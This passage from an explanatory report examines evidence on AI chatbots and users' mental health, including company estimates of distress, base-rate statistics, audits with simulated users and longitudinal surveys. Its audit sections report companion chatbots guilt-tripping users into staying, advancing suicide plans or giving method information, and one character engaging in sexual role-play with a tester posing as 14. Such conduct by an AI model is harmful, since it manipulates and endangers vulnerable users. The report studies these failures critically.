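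This is stronger evidence than a single survey, because the researchers could see what people had written before they joined a Replika forum rather than rely on people's memories. But someone's first post there doesn't show when they started using Replika. They might talk to it happily for a year and join the forum only when something goes wrong, in Replika or in the rest of their life. A divorce, for example, could lead a person both to seek out other Replika users and to write about being lonely. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out such events.

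The timing is a particular problem because the data begin in January 2023, shortly before Replika removed erotic role-play, which upset many users. Some people probably joined the forum because of the removal. Their distress would count as a change after starting with Replika, even though it came from losing part of Replika, and the comparison groups would have had no similar event.

The researchers collected people's whole Reddit histories, so the measurements seem to include posts in the Replika forums. If Carla had joined one of those forums and written about her loneliness for the first time, the software would have recorded an increase, even if she had been just as lonely in September. The software was trained to recognise loneliness and suicidal thoughts using forums on those subjects. It was right about 90% of the time in tests, but it could easily misclassify a discussion of why people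 use Replika as a sign of distress.

The paper's abstract also reports "greater grief expression". This is based on how pleasant and how intense people's grief-related words were, so an increase does not show that people wrote about grief more often. Vidler and Middleweek also used software that scores words. It rated posts containing intimate language as more positive than posts about faults, probably because it treats "love" as a happy word even when the writer is mourning.

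Writing about distress can be a good sign if someone who used to hide it has begun to ask for help, and a person in serious trouble may stop posting altogether. Questionnaires at least ask people directly how they feel. Yuan and colleagues could make their result more convincing by excluding everything written in the Replika forums and separately analysing the people who joined well after the 2023 change. If suicidal language still increased, a change of subject and the loss of role-play would be much less likely explanations.

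## Company usage figures and the harm expected by chance

Forum posts come only from people who choose to write them, whereas a chatbot company can search all its users' conversations. In October 2025, two months after the Raines sued, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show signs of crisis or unusual attachment. That June, Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had published a study of emotional conversations. Neither company measured whether its chatbot had caused anyone's distress.

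### OpenAI's weekly estimates

The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). The technology newsletter Platformer converted them into numbers of people, using OpenAI's total of about 800 million weekly users.

| Sign | Share of weekly users | People | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% (also counts implicit signs) |
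| Possibly heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |

The rows overlap, so adding them up would count some people twice. To produce the estimates, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what each kind of conversation looks like, asked outside clinicians to review the guides, and used software to find conversations that matched.

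The attachment row is close to a measure of emotional dependence, because the criterion in OpenAI's guide is exclusive attachment at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. But the software can only analyze what people type. If Carla had used ChatGPT, the software might have missed her unless she had mentioned dropping her climbing club or losing sleep.

A weekly figure also leaves the yearly one very uncertain. If the same people showed suicidal signs every week, the yearly share would be 0.15%, and if they were different people each week, it would be nearly 8%. This means a comparison with the general population can't show whether ChatGPT users are unusually distressed. CDC's *Suicide Data and Statistics* estimates that 4.6 million American adults, or about 1.7%, planned a suicide attempt in 2024. If each of them had planned for only a week, about 0.03% of adults would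 have been planning in any given week, compared with ChatGPT's 0.15%. If they had planned for three months, the weekly share would have been about 0.4%.

OpenAI's announcement gives no sample size, no error rates for the software and no breakdown by age or country. The company calls the analysis initial and warns that the estimates "may change materially". There is no earlier figure to compare them with, so the public can't tell whether signs of attachment became more common after the April 2025 update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that OpenAI's investigators had previously been looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material.

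OpenAI estimates that its updated model gave 65% fewer replies that broke its guidelines on suicide and self-harm, but it does not give the starting rate. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and across 1.2 million people a week the difference could amount to tens of thousands of bad replies. The updated model followed the guidelines in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests and warns in its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* that the error rates do not represent average use, so the 9% failure rate cannot be applied to real users in crisis.

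### Later updates

Neither OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) nor its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) contains new estimates of how many users show signs of distress. The May publication reports safer replies in OpenAI's own tests. It also describes how warning signs can be spread across separate conversations that each look harmless alone. The October estimates would have missed some people at risk if the software behind them read each conversation separately.

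In October 2026, OpenAI published its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. Teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on it on average, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). Two per cent of a very large group is still many teenagers, and the average does not describe their use.

凤凰网's *OpenAI首份青少年报告* (2026), a Chinese article based on a Reuters story, reports that nearly half of teenagers' chats paused or ended within five minutes of a reminder to take a break. Many chats would have ended in that time anyway, though OpenAI presents the figure as a sign that its measures are working. The company could find out how many would have ended without the reminder by withholding it from a random group of users.

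### Anthropic's 2.9%

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) examined about 4.5 million randomly sampled conversations from free and Pro accounts. An automated tool, Clio, sorted them so that staff could study patterns without reading individual chats. Anthropic excluded requests to write stories and other content, and kept role play only if the user had sent at least four messages. It classed 131,484 conversations, or 2.9%, as affective, meaning personal exchanges motivated by an emotional or psychological need.

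Most of these conversations were about interpersonal advice or coaching, including career changes. Companionship and role play together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic or sexual role play less than 0.1%. The 2.9% figure is nearly 20 times OpenAI's figure for emotional attachment, but it includes ordinary requests for advice as well as signs of trouble, and it is a share of conversations rather than of people.

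Counting conversations can make intense use look rare. Suppose Carla had one three-hour conversation with Claude each night while a classmate had 20 short ones about homework. Carla would account for under 5% of their conversations but perhaps most of their time. Anthropic did not analyse individual users or follow them over time, and acknowledges that this makes emotional dependency difficult to study. Claude is restricted to adults and trained to discourage romantic role play, so Anthropic's figure is a poor guide to Character.AI or Replika. No maker of a dedicated companion app appears to have published a comparable estimate.

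Anthropic also found that users' language usually became slightly more positive during affective conversations. But people often begin by describing a problem, so, as Anthropic notes, their first messages may be the most negative regardless of how Claude replies.

A later Anthropic analysis of a million conversations found that about 6% sought personal advice, according to the University of Michigan's *People are asking AI models for life advice*. That category includes personal finance and job offers, so the higher figure does not show that emotional use of Claude doubled.

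### How many deaths would happen anyway?

Even if a chatbot had no effect on suicide, some of its users would die by suicide every year. The American Association of Suicidology's *U.S.A. SUICIDE* (2026), which uses official death records, gives a 2024 rate of 13.2 per 100,000 Americans aged 15 to 24. At that base rate, about 132 of every million users that age would die by suicide each year.

If the chatbot raised the rate by 10%, there would be about 145 deaths. The 13 additional deaths would be a very serious harm, but they would be hard to detect in the total. With no change in the underlying risk, the count could easily fall anywhere from about 110 to 155 by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% rise, researchers would need to follow roughly six million users for a year, even if they knew exactly how many deaths to expect.

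They would not know that number exactly. The national rate for this age group fell from 15.2 to 13.6 per 100,000 between 2021 and 2022, or 16 fewer deaths per million. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, so it can't explain the fall. The users' ages also matter, because the rate is 9.4 per 100,000 at ages 15 to 19 and 17.0 at ages 20 to 24. If one in six of the million users were in the older group instead of the younger one, the expected number of deaths would rise by about 13, as much as the chatbot's supposed effect.

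Larger samples make chance results less likely but do not reduce confounding, because people who confide in a chatbot may already be more depressed than others their age.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a similar calculation for the whole world. *I haven’t had a good night of sleep since ChatGPT launched* (Roytburg, 2025) quotes his estimate that about 15,000 people die by suicide each week. If 10% of them use ChatGPT, that is 1,500 a week. Altman suggested that they may have talked to ChatGPT and died anyway. The 1,500 is an expected number based on ChatGPT's share of the population, not a count of cases, and many of those people may never have mentioned suicide to ChatGPT.

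With so many users, OpenAI could face dozens of lawsuits over deaths even if ChatGPT had caused none of them. A list of users who died, however long, therefore can't show causation. Researchers would need to know whether more users died than would have without the chatbot.

### Why a base rate cannot clear a company

A chatbot could cause 20 deaths among the million users and prevent 20 others, so the total could be normal even though some of those deaths would not have happened without the chatbot.

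A small overall rise can also hide a large rise in a small group. Suppose the 13 additional deaths all occurred among 10,000 very dependent users. At the average rate, one or two of them would have died in a year. Even if their earlier troubles made their base rate five times the average, about seven deaths would be expected, so the chatbot would have roughly tripled the number. If a member of that group died, the chatbot would more likely than not be the cause, even though the rate among all users had risen by only 10%.

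The evidence in an individual case can also be much more specific than the base rate. In Adam Raine's chat log, ChatGPT discouraged him from leaving a sign that might have led his family to intervene. The number of 16-year-olds who die by suicide each year is relevant to how surprising his death was, but it does little to explain the effect of that reply.

### When a flag is wrong

False alarms affect estimates like OpenAI's, just as they affect the labelling of donated chat logs. Suppose 0.15% of users have a condition, the same share as in OpenAI's estimate for suicidal signs. Suppose also that a detector flags 90% of the users who have it (its sensitivity) and correctly leaves 99.9% of the others unflagged (its specificity).

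| Among one million users | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the condition | 1,350 | 150 | 1,500 |
| Do not have it | 999 | 997,501 | 998,500 |
| All users | 2,349 | 997,651 | 1,000,000 |

Only 1,350 (about 57%) of the 2,349 people the detector flags have the condition. It wrongly flags only one in every 1,000 unaffected people, but there are so many of them that this adds up to 999 people. If it wrongly flagged two in 1,000, only about 40% of the people it flagged would have the condition.

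OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to catch enough genuine cases, but it does not say whether it corrected its published percentages for them. If the 0.15% were simply the share of users flagged by this hypothetical detector, the true share would be about 0.06%, or roughly 450,000 people instead of 1.2 million. The true share could also be higher than 0.15%. If the detector missed half of the genuine cases and wrongly flagged only one in 10,000 unaffected people, the true share would be 0.28%, or over 2 million people.

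The harm from a false alarm depends on what the company does after a flag. An unnecessary message about a helpline does little harm. Roytburg reports that OpenAI was considering contacting the authorities when a minor seriously discussed suicide and the company could not reach the parents. Among 800 million weekly users of all ages, the 99.9% detector would wrongly flag about 800,000 people a week, so a company would need further checks before contacting the authorities. A long series of flags on one account, such as the 377 flagged messages alleged in Adam Raine's case, is a stronger warning than a single flag.

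Missed cases are harder for outsiders to count. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* reports that testers received no alerts when they discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's account. OpenAI replied that alerts can take several hours to start working after accounts are linked, according to 凤凰网. The testers answered that some accounts had been linked long enough.

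### Who holds the missing data

A simple first step would be for independent clinicians to read a random sample of conversations, including ones the software had not flagged, and publish how often the software was right. They would need to read very many unflagged conversations to find the rare cases it had missed. This audit would improve the estimate of how many users show signs of distress but would not show what happened to them.

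To measure harm, researchers would need to link usage records to health records. OpenAI and Character Technologies have records of how long people chat, which model they use and what they write, at least until users delete their chats. Hospitals, insurers and death registries have records of suicide attempts and deaths. In the United States, approved researchers can match a list of people against the National Death Index, a federal database. Linking records would be easier in Denmark, because each person has a single number that all the national registers use.

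Suicide attempts would be much easier to study than deaths because they are far more common. CDC estimates that 2.2 million American adults attempted suicide in 2024, compared with 48,824 suicide deaths at all ages. Under the same simplified assumptions, researchers could detect a 10% rise in attempts with about 100,000 adult users instead of several million. A study based on hospital records would need more users, because those records miss attempts that never led to treatment.

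*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (2026) compared people's ChatGPT histories with their scores on a depression questionnaire. Mental health was the subject of 5.7% of conversations among people with higher scores and 3.1% among the others. Even people with more symptoms mostly talked to ChatGPT about other things, so a company can't identify everyone who is depressed from the subjects they raise. A questionnaire score also can't show whether ChatGPT made anyone's depression better or worse. No public study appears to have linked chatbot records to medical or death records.

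Linking the records would let researchers compare people with similar medical histories and see whether their health changed before or after their chatbot use did, although it would not remove confounding. The strongest design would use a company's own experiments. If OpenAI gave a new safeguard to a random half of its users, an independent body could count hospital visits in both halves without giving the company anyone's medical records. The linkage would need users' consent or a regulator's approval, and the users who refused might be those with the most they wanted to keep private.

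## Tests in which researchers pose as users

In an audit, researchers open an account, pose as an invented user and record the chatbot's replies. Anyone can do this, whereas only the company can search all its users' chats. Because the testers choose the messages, they can directly observe how the chatbot treats someone who seems lonely or suicidal, but not whether its replies would harm a real person.

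### How an audit works

In the simplest audits, testers send the same message to every product. *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* describes one in which experimenters sent over 1,000 crisis messages, some vague and some explicit, to five companion apps. More than half of the replies were unhelpful or risky. Sending identical messages allows a fair comparison but doesn't show how a chatbot behaves later in a conversation. Many newer audits therefore use a second language model to play the user, with a profile, a problem and instructions about what to disclose and when. Juneja and Lomidze (2026) generated 1,674 conversations with Replika this way for *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*.

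Testers need to repeat each conversation, because a chatbot can answer the same message differently each time. A single screenshot shows that a reply is possible, but not how often the chatbot gives it. Suppose a tester sends Carla's February message to her character in ten new chats, and seven of the replies fail to mention help. Even then, the character's true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 35% to 93%.

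Clinicians can score the chatbots' replies without knowing which product produced them, but they can't read tens of thousands of conversations, so large audits use a language model instead. The failure rate also depends on whether testers count replies or conversations. If a chatbot sends one bad reply in every 20-reply conversation, its failure rate is 5% when testers count replies and 100% when they count conversations.

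### Common Sense Media's teenage accounts

Common Sense Media and Stanford's Brainstorm lab published tests of Character.AI, Nomi, Replika and other companion apps in April 2025. They concluded that nobody under 18 should use these products, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Companions Decoded* (2025). The Markup's *Kids should avoid AI companion bots under force of law, assessment says* (2025) reports that they also tested a Snapchat bot.

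For Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (2025) of Character.AI, testers used accounts modelled on teenagers and adults and tried to draw out sexual content, manipulation, violence and encouragement of self-harm. The characters refused many of the sexual requests from teenage accounts. But when some testers switched to voice mode, the restrictions seemed to disappear, and one character would take part in sexual role play with a tester who had given their age as 14.

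The assessment calls the harms "easily replicated" and gives examples. These show that the app could produce such replies, but readers can't tell how often it did. The assessment also repeats allegations from the family lawsuits as documented cases, which adds no new evidence.

Character.AI has said it cares "deeply about the safety of our users" and has pointed to new features for teenagers. Its later ban on open-ended chat for minors also closed the voice-mode loophole, except for children who give a false birth date. The chief executives of Nomi and Replika have said their apps are for adults only, and Replika's chief executive acknowledged that some users try to get around its age restrictions. An enforced age limit is a fair answer to tests that use teenage accounts, but it does not excuse dangerous replies to adults.

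### Companion apps and general assistants in the same crises

*Characteristics and Safety of Consumer Chatbots for Emergent Adolescent Health Concerns* (Brewster, Zahedivash and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study, compared 15 companion chatbots with 10 general assistants. One researcher posed as a teenager and had three conversations with each chatbot, one about suicidal thoughts, one about a sexual assault and one about substance use. Two paediatricians scored the 75 conversations without knowing which chatbot was in each.

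| What the paediatricians found | Companion chatbots (45 conversations) | General assistants (30 conversations) |
|---|---|---|
| Appropriate response | 22% | 83% |
| Recognised the need for further care | 40% | 90% |
| Referred the user to a specific resource | 11% | 73% |
| Top rating for empathy | 42% | 93% |

The last row is the most surprising because companion apps offer warmth. A character that stays in role may sound affectionate but still miss what the person is going through.

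The study tested each chatbot only once in each situation, so its results for any single product are unreliable, but the gap in results between companion chatbots and general assistants is far too large to be chance. The typical companion site in the sample had about 1.8 million visits a month, compared with 152 million for the typical general assistant. The result may therefore describe small companies with few safety staff better than it describes Character.AI.

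*The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents* (Clark, 2025) describes a smaller test, which put six harmful proposals from invented teenagers to ten chatbots. The two companion bots endorsed 58% of the proposals, and the eight that acted as therapists endorsed 25%. All ten reacted to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity".

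### Crisis tests of products from 2026

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026) provides more recent figures for individual products. The researchers, from a Singapore government agency and the safety organisation FAR.AI, tested Replika, three Character.AI characters and four general assistants in mid-2026. A language model played six people aged 13 to 68, including a teenage girl and an elderly widow. Each person had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. The team ran each version ten times with each chatbot, collecting 960 conversations of 20 exchanges each.

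Another model, GPT-5.4, then checked each reply for nine harmful behaviours, including encouraging a plan, shaming the user, substituting for professional care and displacing human contact.

| Product | Conversations with five or more harmful flags | Flags for displacing human contact, per conversation (user has no plan) |
|---|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" | 92.5% | 2.4 |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" | 86.7% | 2.3 |
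| Character.AI, "Best Friend" | 85.0% | 2.4 |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% | 4.0 |
| Replika | 76.7% | 1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% | 2.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% | 2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% | 0.6 |

The first column probably makes the companion apps look somewhat worse than they are. When users had a plan, the most common flag on these apps was for standing in for professional care, at five to seven flags per conversation. Those flags alone could put a conversation over the threshold, but two of the six experts who reviewed the definitions had disagreed with the one for this flag. The experts did not check the judge's flags, so nobody knows how many were wrong. The judge was also an OpenAI model assessing a newer OpenAI model.

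Narrower measures are more convincing. Of the 240 companion-app conversations in which the user had a suicide plan, 71% contained at least one reply flagged for glorifying suicide, moving the plan forward or giving information about methods. Only 18% of the 240 included any referral to crisis help, compared with 97% for the general assistants. In one conversation, the widow said she was about to act on her plan, and Replika answered as though wishing her good night. In another, a Character.AI filter interrupted only after 18 exchanges, and the character then carried on as before.

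The label "companion app" is too crude, because Grok, a general assistant, replied about as badly as Replika even though it recognised the danger in 85% of conversations. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the failures come from training, hidden instructions or some other part of the product. The three Character.AI characters they tested also can't represent the millions on the platform, especially since they chose one for being hostile.

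In the table's second column, GPT-5.5 has about as many flags for displacing human contact as the Character.AI characters, and more than Replika, so these counts don't show that companion apps are especially prone to isolating people. Some of the flags may be for phrases like "I'm here", which can be kind or possessive depending on what comes next. The general assistants also encouraged human contact much more often, so counting only the harmful flags gives a one-sided picture of their behaviour.

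### Which failures have companies fixed?

General assistants now handle explicit statements about suicide better than they used to. A review, *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, reports significant improvement over earlier models. It also describes a test by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, in which researchers posed as a 13-year-old who self-harmed and 44% of the chatbot's replies were harmful. In November 2025, Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI with teenage accounts. It credited the companies with progress on suicide prevention but found that the chatbots missed signs of other conditions, such as eating disorders and psychosis.

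Recent models still have trouble with hints. In *SAFE-Teen*, Mock, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran 32,555 simulated conversations with 18 models, including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. Clinicians wrote 106 situations involving teenagers, and the team expanded these into 983 versions, which differed, for example, in whether the teenager accepted or refused an offer of help. A language model judged the chatbots against 22 safety criteria.

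The team ran every conversation with and without a hidden instruction telling the chatbot that the user was aged 13 to 17 and that it should put safety first and avoid fostering dependence. The overall failure rate was 43.3% without the instruction and 24.9% with it. A model failed a criterion in a given situation if it failed in any of about nine versions of that situation, so these rates are not shares of conversations. Without the instruction, about 20% to 24% of ratings were failures in the conversations that compared accepting help with refusing it.

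| Model | Failure rate without the instruction |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol (lowest) | 14.0% |
| All 18 models | 43.3% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (highest) | 62.4% |

The instruction reduced failures most on the criteria about relationships. Failures on the emotional dependence criterion fell from 54% to 15%, and failures to refuse a romantic or sexual relationship fell from 26% to 5%. A company could apparently prevent much of this behaviour with a one-paragraph instruction. But most of the improved replies on dependence only partly met the criterion, which also requires the chatbot to help reduce the user's reliance on it.

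The models still failed to respond to indirect signs of suicide risk 52% of the time. After recent self-harm, they failed about 75% of the time, but passing required checking for both suicidal intent and injury, so a kind reply with a helpline number could still fail. Some models' written reasoning mentioned a danger but did not pursue it because the teenager had already refused help. Although it is usually polite to respect a refusal, someone hiding suicidal thoughts may well refuse the first offer.

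Mock and colleagues tested the models through developer APIs, without the instructions and age-related safeguards that OpenAI adds for teenagers using ChatGPT. They did not test any companion apps, where there is little sign of progress. About 11% of companion conversations included a referral in the 2025 comparison by Brewster and colleagues, and about 12% did in the 2026 tests by Liao and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the situations and products differed.

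Apps sold as AI therapy can also put users at risk. Common Sense Media's *Some AI Mental Health Apps Are Actively Harmful for Teens* (2026) covers more than 3,100 exchanges with five such apps and rates one of the most popular an "unacceptable" risk.

### Saying goodbye to a companion

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), by Julian De Freitas and colleagues, examined how companion apps respond to an ordinary goodbye, whereas the audits above all start with a user in trouble. A language model played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then sent a line such as "I think I'll log off now". The team collected 200 replies from each of six apps, and two people sorted them.

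The chatbots pressured the user to stay in 59.0% of replies on PolyBuzz, 57.0% on Talkie, 31.0% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, an app designed for well-being, never did. The paper's average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it would give 31.2%. No real person was leaving in these tests, although the abstract refers to "real farewells". When the researchers separately studied actual users of three apps, they found that nearly a quarter said goodbye before leaving, while the rest left without a farewell for the chatbot to answer.

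The pressure varied from mild to disturbing. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon. About a fifth (roughly 8% of all goodbyes on the five apps) implied that leaving would hurt the companion. In 13% of the manipulative replies, the companion acted as though it could physically stop the user or would not let them go.

The researchers then tested whether these replies keep people talking. They had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with "Jessie", a companion they had built on GPT-4, and then say goodbye. Each person received one of six replies at random and could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes.

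| Jessie's reply | Average further messages | Average further seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Wished the user a calm day | 0.23 | 16 |
| Pleaded that it existed only for the user | 0.93 | 42 |
| Protested that they were leaving already | 0.98 | 43 |
| Complained of not getting an answer | 1.46 | 55 |
| Grabbed the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 |
| Said it had one more thing to say | 3.60 | 98 |

Each user's reply was chosen at random, so differences between the users can't easily explain these results. The effect of the last reply recurred in a second experiment with 1,160 people, and it was about as large after a five-minute chat as after a 15-minute one. The paper's figure of up to 14 times more messages is correct, but it is so high partly because people who received the neutral reply sent almost none.

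The neutral reply also closed the conversation, whereas the others invited an answer. Many people would probably also have answered a friendly question from Jessie, such as what they were having for dinner. Comparing the pressuring replies with such a question would show how much of the effect came from the pressure.

### Longer chats and lasting dependence

Together, the audit and the experiments are strong evidence that some companion apps behave in a way that prolongs use. The pressure appeared after only a few messages, mostly in new chats or on new accounts, so it did not depend on a long relationship. Flourish let users leave without pressure, which shows that companion apps don't have to behave this way. The studies don't establish whether anyone at these companies planned the behaviour. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* leaves open whether it comes from developers' instructions,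 training for engagement or a side effect of training. For example, a model that has learned from romantic fiction may plead with users to stay even if nobody intended it to.

The experiments are much weaker evidence of emotional dependence. The largest average effect was under two minutes of extra conversation, and the researchers did not check whether participants came back the next day. They read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in three-quarters of them the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and some were annoyed. Questionnaires linked the extra conversation to curiosity and anger, but not to enjoyment or guilt.

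Some of the pressure might drive people away. In a further experiment, 1,137 adults each read one of the replies and imagined receiving it from an app. They then rated how much they wanted to stop using the app on a 100-point scale. The score was 46 for the neutral reply, 70 for the plea and 74 for the arm-grabbing reply. The hint of one more thing to say did not raise the score, so a company that wanted longer sessions without complaints would have most reason to use it. De Freitas (2026), in an announcement for a talk on the work, adds that people who suspected manipulation were less likely to keep chatting out of curiosity.

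None of these participants had a history with Jessie. The Replika users who wrote on Reddit about feeling guilty had often talked to their companion for much longer, and a plea from it could affect them very differently. De Freitas predicts that pleas will work better on people who are already attached. Researchers could test this by randomly removing the pleas from some users' apps for several months, then comparing how easily the two groups cut down on using the app.

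### From test conversations to real users

Most audits end long before the worst conversations in the lawsuits did. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) stopped after at most ten exchanges in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health interactions*, and the largest tests of 2026 stopped at 20. Jonathan Gavalas and Gemini exchanged more than 4,700 messages. Safeguards can weaken as a conversation gets longer, as Moore and colleagues found when they added hundreds of earlier messages to their test. A new account also has no stored memories, whereas Carla's character could draw on months of what she had confided. Chu and colleagues therefore argue that audits built on preset crisis messages miss how companions respond in sustained use.

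Testers may also push harder than most users do. Liao and colleagues wrote each of their invented users to escalate, and Common Sense Media's testers went looking for bad replies. Mock and colleagues measured the effect of pushing. When the chatbot had no safety instruction, failures on diagnosing mental illness rose by about 12 percentage points if the teenager kept pressing after a refusal, and failures on emotional dependence rose by about 18 points if the teenager refused outside help. With the instruction, the increase in failures on emotional dependence was less than two points. But some real users do push. Gavalas repeatedly drew Gemini back into character, so a tester who never insisted would miss the failures that mattered most in his case.

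These tests depend on how realistically the models play users. Clinicians rated the simulated teenager in SAFE-Teen as mostly or very realistic, but no teenagers checked the messages. Real teenagers may joke, change the subject or disappear for a week after mentioning self-harm, which a model told to disclose a problem is unlikely to do.

Published results also go out of date quickly. SAFE-Teen appeared a month after the Singapore tests and already covered newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Companion apps are harder to track, because companies often update them without announcing a new version. An outsider has to rerun a test to find out whether a dangerous reply from June would still occur in December. Testing today's Character.AI also can't establish how the app would have answered Sewell Setzer in February 2024. That would require a working copy of the version he used, if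 the company has kept one.

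## Surveys that follow users over time

Audits test chatbots with invented users, so they can't measure whether real users become lonelier over time. Most surveys collect answers only once, so they can show that companion users are lonelier than other people, but not whether the loneliness or the chatbot use came first. To find out, some researchers have surveyed the same people again months later.

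### What a single survey can show

Between May and August 2026, Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital surveyed people aged 15 to 22 online in 16 countries. Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, gives the sample as more than 16,000, while Antipov (2026), in *Алгоритм выслушает, но не спасёт*, gives an exact figure of 15,925. Of the respondents, 33% had used AI as a companion, and those who used it as a friend reported more loneliness.

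The result fits either direction of cause, and the researchers wrote that they could not tell which was right. Other results suggest that the link may not be specific to AI. Loneliness was also more common among people who often talked online with strangers or online-only friends, and people with online-only friends were more likely to use AI for company. Someone with few friends nearby may turn to strangers, online-only friends and AI. Young people with no trusted adult outside their family were more likely to lack every kind of friendship the survey measured, and they may also be more likely to confide in a chatbot.

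Most companion users in the survey had at least one strong in-person friendship. About 93% of all participants had one, and even if everyone in the other 7% used an AI companion, nearly four in five companion users would still have had one.

Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes, in *The Heterogeneous Effects of AI Companionship*, surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and built a statistical model that explained about half of the variation in their loneliness. Neuroticism (a tendency towards worry and low mood), the size of a person's social network and problematic use directly predicted loneliness, but the amount of use did not. Heavy use may lead to problematic use, so a model that includes both could understate the effect of heavy use.

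### Thirty students who said Replika had saved them

Maples, Cerit and colleagues (2024) reported in *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* that 3% of the Replika users they surveyed credited the app with keeping them from suicide. In late 2021 the researchers emailed people from a list of the app's users and surveyed 1,006 adult students who had used it for over a month. Thirty wrote, without being asked about it, that Replika had stopped them from attempting suicide. One believed it had "almost certainly" been solely responsible for stopping them on at least one occasion.

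The 30 users' reports that Replika kept them from acting on suicidal thoughts should be examined as carefully as reports that it drove users to attempt suicide. The researchers had no chat logs, clinical records or comparison group. Most people who think about suicide do not attempt it, so some of the 30 would probably have survived without the app. Still, they were describing their own reasons for not acting, which they knew better than a relative could. Their accounts deserve at least as much weight as forum posts in which users blame an app for their distress.

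The survey probably made Replika look better than it is, because it excluded anyone who had given up on the app within a month and could not include anyone who had died by suicide. The 3% also can't be applied to Replika's users in general. Maples and colleagues put the number of users at almost 25 million, and 3% of them would be about 750,000 people saved from a suicide attempt, which is not credible. The students surveyed were also unusually lonely. On a standard scale, 90% counted as lonely, compared with about 53% of American students in earlier research.

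The help may have come from a safeguard. In 2021 Replika immediately referred users to a crisis line or similar service if they used words associated with suicidal thoughts, and clinical psychologists had written some of its replies. Companion apps rarely made such referrals in the 2026 tests by Liao and colleagues, so the students' accounts are poor evidence about current apps. But the accounts do make it plausible that a companion chatbot can protect some users.

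### Character.AI users a year later

Several of the researchers who had collected donated Character.AI chats also followed users of the app over time. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 American adults who had used it for over a month, then surveyed 439 of them again after an average of 12 months.

They measured chatbot use in three ways:

- **Intensity** combined daily time on the app with questions such as whether it was part of the person's routine and whether they felt out of touch without it.
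- **Companionship use** came from people's stated purposes and, separately, from their own descriptions of the relationship, which a language model sorted.
- **Self-disclosure** was how much more open people felt they could be with a chatbot.

Well-being was the average of six answers on a seven-point scale, covering life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, belonging and support from others. In the second survey only, the researchers also asked how much time people spent with others in person.

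The study mainly tested whether early chatbot use predicted later well-being among people who had started out equally well. The researchers split any such link into a direct part, which does not go through later use, and an indirect part, which does. The indirect part has two steps. People who used the app intensively in the first survey tended to do so in the second (a link of 0.42), and people who used it intensively in the second survey had slightly lower well-being than their earlier answers predicted (−0.08). Multiplying the two gives an indirect link of about −0.03.

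These figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's scores vary. About two-thirds of people usually score within one standard deviation of the average.

A second version of the model tested whether chatbot use displaces time with other people. Intensive users spent less time with others (−0.17), and people who spent more time with others had higher well-being (0.14). Multiplying the two gives an indirect association between intensive use and well-being of about −0.02.

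| Measure of chatbot use | Early use and later well-being, direct link | Indirect link through later use | Link from later use through time with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | −0.03 (−0.13 to 0.06) | −0.03 (−0.07 to −0.00) | −0.02 (−0.05 to −0.01) |
| Companionship, from people's descriptions | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) | −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.00) | −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.01) |
| Companionship, from stated purposes | −0.03 (−0.09 to 0.03) | −0.01 (−0.03 to 0.00) | Not reported |
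| Self-disclosure | −0.04 (−0.12 to 0.05) | −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.00) | −0.02 (−0.04 to −0.01) |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals, the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. A value of −0.00 is just below zero. None of the direct links is statistically significant, because every interval in that column includes zero. Three of the four indirect links through later use are significant, but only narrowly.

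### How small is −0.03?

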